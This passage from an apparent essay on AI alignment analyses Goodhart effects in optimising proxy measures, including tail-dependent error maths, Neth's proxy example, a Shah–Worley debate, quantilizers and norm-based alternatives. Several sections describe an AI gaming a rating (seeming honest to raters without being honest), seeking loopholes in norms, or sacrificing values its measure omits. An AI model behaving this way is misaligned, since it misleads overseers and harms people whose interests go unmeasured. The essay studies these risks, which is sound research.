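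*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) also takes the context as given. In its simulated ride-hailing service, drivers often prefer a route other than the recommended one, and their preferences vary with features of the roads. The method learns a distribution of preferences for each set of conditions, then assigns drivers to passengers to limit the risk of bad surprises. It predicted the cost of the assignments in the simulation much more accurately than the competing methods did. A defender of the statistical view might hope for roughly this result, since the method uses patterns of choice without assuming that anyone has a single ranking. But the service didn't control the features of the roads. If it could also decide what drivers saw on their maps, it would be partly creating the preferences it was supposed to predict.

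To stop an optimiser from choosing the wording, designers could fix one version or draw versions at random from a list. Either method would produce a fixed table, but someone still has to choose the version or write the list. Mara could do this herself if her views about which wordings are fair are steadier than her answers.

### What a high score is worth

Worley's fifth premise, about Goodhart effects, draws on *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An agent that searches for the option with the highest measured value will tend to find one whose measured value exceeds its true value. The harm depends on how the measurement errors are distributed, and is easy to calculate in some simple cases.

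Let *V* be an option's true value and *X* the error in measuring it, so that its score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and both follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. If an option scores 4, its value and its error add up to 4, and since they have the same distribution, there is no reason to expect more from one than from the other. On average, each contributes 2. In general,

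E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2,

so the expected true value is half the score. If the variances differ, the true share becomes var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

The next table shows the average result when an optimiser searches more and more options of this kind and picks the highest-scoring one. Results are in standard deviations of true value.

| Options searched | Highest score | True value of that option | Best true value available |
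|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The true value of what the optimiser finds is always half its score. As the optimiser searches harder, both the true value and the shortfall grow. Anyone who took the scores literally would be disappointed, but would still be better off with a more powerful optimiser.

Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often, can remove this benefit. Suppose one option in ten has an error above 10, one in a hundred has an error above 100, one in a thousand has an error above 1,000, and so on, while true values still rarely go beyond 3 in either direction. The largest error among 1,000 options will typically be about 1,000, and the next largest will be hundreds of points smaller. Differences in true value are then far too small to affect which option wins, so the winner's true value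 is practically a random draw, with an expected value close to zero.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider picking at random from the options that score above some threshold, where error and value are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected true value falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the value's. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution, with a finite mean, half of a high score would still come from true value on average.

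Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were also light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. The models were small, and the researchers doubt that errors in real systems are independent of value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the strength of the effect depends critically on the tail of the gap between goal and measure. They find that optimising the measure can be counterproductive when the tail is long.

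### When the measure leaves something out

Independent errors can make optimisation useless, but on average they don't make the outcome worse than a random pick. Optimisation does worse than random on average only if a high score comes at the expense of something valuable, which can happen when a measure leaves out part of what people care about.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), where true value is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can't exceed 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that measures only happiness will put everything into it and end up with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, true value rises slightly, from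 4 to 4.25, because there was less beauty to lose.

Neth builds on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If every feature takes resources to provide, then fully maximising a measure drives every feature it omits down to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that this does harm if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and any outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. This seems plausible for most people's lives. The theorem covers where the optimiser ends up, but not how soon things start to go wrong.

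The optimiser that cares only about happiness obeys the axioms of decision theory, including completeness and transitivity, but its preferences still leave out beauty. Obeying the axioms, which Neth also considers as a solution, would make an agent maximise some utility function but would not by itself avoid the problem.

A von Neumann winner has the same weakness, because it beats or ties every alternative only on the comparisons that people made or a model predicted. If those comparisons left something out, the winner won't reflect it either.

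*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The first claim is too strong for cases like Neth's, where one can calculate the breaking point exactly, but it is much more reasonable for a system whose errors nobody has been able to describe.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah challenged Worley on this point in the comments on the 2020 research agenda. Shah agreed that people are confused about human values but doubted that anyone needed to resolve the confusion before building a safe AI. His friends were confused about values too, but he considered them more or less aligned with him. He thought a superintelligent AI system that was like them sounded broadly fine.

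Worley replied that friends are safe only because they are not very good at getting what they want, and that a superintelligent system with the same rough understanding would optimise so hard that it would stop being aligned. Shah asked whether it would be good or bad for the world if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected it to be bad, because people's blunders mostly cancel out but greater power magnifies them, as it has for well-intentioned dictators.

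Shah found this hard to believe and asked whether Worley would want to make people less intelligent, since Shah thought it would be surprising if people already happened to be at the ideal level. Worley accepted that, leaving aside outside threats such as asteroids, humanity would probably be safer from itself if people were less intelligent.

Worley also thought that judging alignment from behaviour left too much room for error. Shah answered that he relied on much more than behaviour. With friends, he used a general understanding of how people work, and with an AI system he would want to know what its training rewarded and how it answered hypothetical questions early on. Worley said that the gap would still be large. Shah complained that Worley kept asserting that Goodhart effects were strong without arguing for it, and Worley pointed to an earlier essay on the subject.

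That essay, *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, argues that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. This is correct but does not answer Shah. In the table above, the optimiser's results fall short of its estimates at every level of power, yet it still does more good the harder it searches. To show that a superintelligent friend would be dangerous, Worley would need to argue that the friend's errors are heavy-tailed, or that the friend would sacrifice things the rest of us care about. Neth's example makes the second possibility realistic, though a friend who listened to objections might notice the loss of beauty before it was complete. Shah's comparison also assumes that an AI would resemble a friend in the ways that matter, which is a large part of what people who worry about AI alignment dispute.

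Worley proposes narrowing the gap by modelling the process that generates preferences instead of the preferences themselves. This would help most in the normal case, where the danger is already mild and halving the spread of the errors raises the true share of a high score from 1/2 to 4/5. A more accurate measure would help much less with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier. Even if all of them were divided by ten, an optimiser could find an error of the same size by searching ten times as many options.

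A commenter on the earlier essay thought that Worley had been too quick to dismiss another remedy, which is to optimise less. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of taking the best. In the normal case, its picks have an average true value of about 1.24, against zero for random picks from all the options, although Worley had doubted that it could do much better than that. With heavy-tailed errors it may gain little, but it also limits the danger, because an outcome that a random pick would produce once in a million times can come up at most once in 100,000. The system will still be dangerous if the original set of options is dangerous.

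### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should follow norms suited to its role, as a good assistant does, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They argue that preferences can't be the basic target for a general assistant because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and because preferences change with time and context.

This approach deals with the problem of wording. A doctor might know that patients are more likely to accept an operation when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die. A table of the patients' choices doesn't show which figure to mention, but a norm of informed consent requires the doctor to present both fairly, whichever way the patient then decides. Likewise, an assistant could buy Mara cigarettes when she asked for them but never try to tempt her, and it could remind her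 about her course if she had asked it to. It wouldn't need to weigh her wish against her craving.

The proposal would also change what developers ask people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A person asked which of two answers is better must weigh honesty, tone, length and anything else that occurs to her. If she is asked only which is more honest, she has fewer considerations whose weight could shift with context. Her answers would plausibly be steadier, though this needs testing.

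But norms have some of the same difficulties as preferences. People's support for a rule can also depend on how it is presented, as the experiments in Ohio and Bonn suggested. A negotiation about how an AI should behave might be just as sensitive to who drafts the options. Preferences will also still have some influence on the result, because they partly guide the people negotiating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that an agreement requires less than a shared ranking would. Two people may accept the same rule about consent for different reasons, without having to agree on how important health is.

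Goodhart effects can also return. If developers train an AI to earn high ratings for honesty, it may find answers that seem honest to the raters but aren't. A norm is safer as a limit on what the AI may do than as a quantity to maximise, but an AI pursuing some other goal will still have a reason to look for loopholes. Human roles are also meant for people with roughly human abilities, and nobody has much experience of what makes an assistant good when it is far more capable than everyone it assists.

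Later work has mostly built on the criticism, and supports it more than the proposed solution. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions whether aligning a machine with people's preferences aligns it with their values.

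*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" for AI and institutions, which would describe values and norms in enough detail to separate lasting values from passing preferences. The proposal goes further towards the structural view than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues need to, because it assumes that people have lasting values. A norm against manipulative wording would protect Mara even if she had no lasting values.

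Halpern and colleagues instead keep using people's preferences but make the rule for combining them explicit. The commenter who defended quantilizers doubted that human preferences are uniform enough for "alignment" to mean one coherent ideal, which is a reason for caution about any single target. An assistant could also use both norms and preferences. It might follow agreed rules about wording, consent and temptation, and within those rules use Mara's past choices to decide which fruit to buy. Her preferences would then need only enough order for that task, and the assistant would have no say in how anyone asked her about them.
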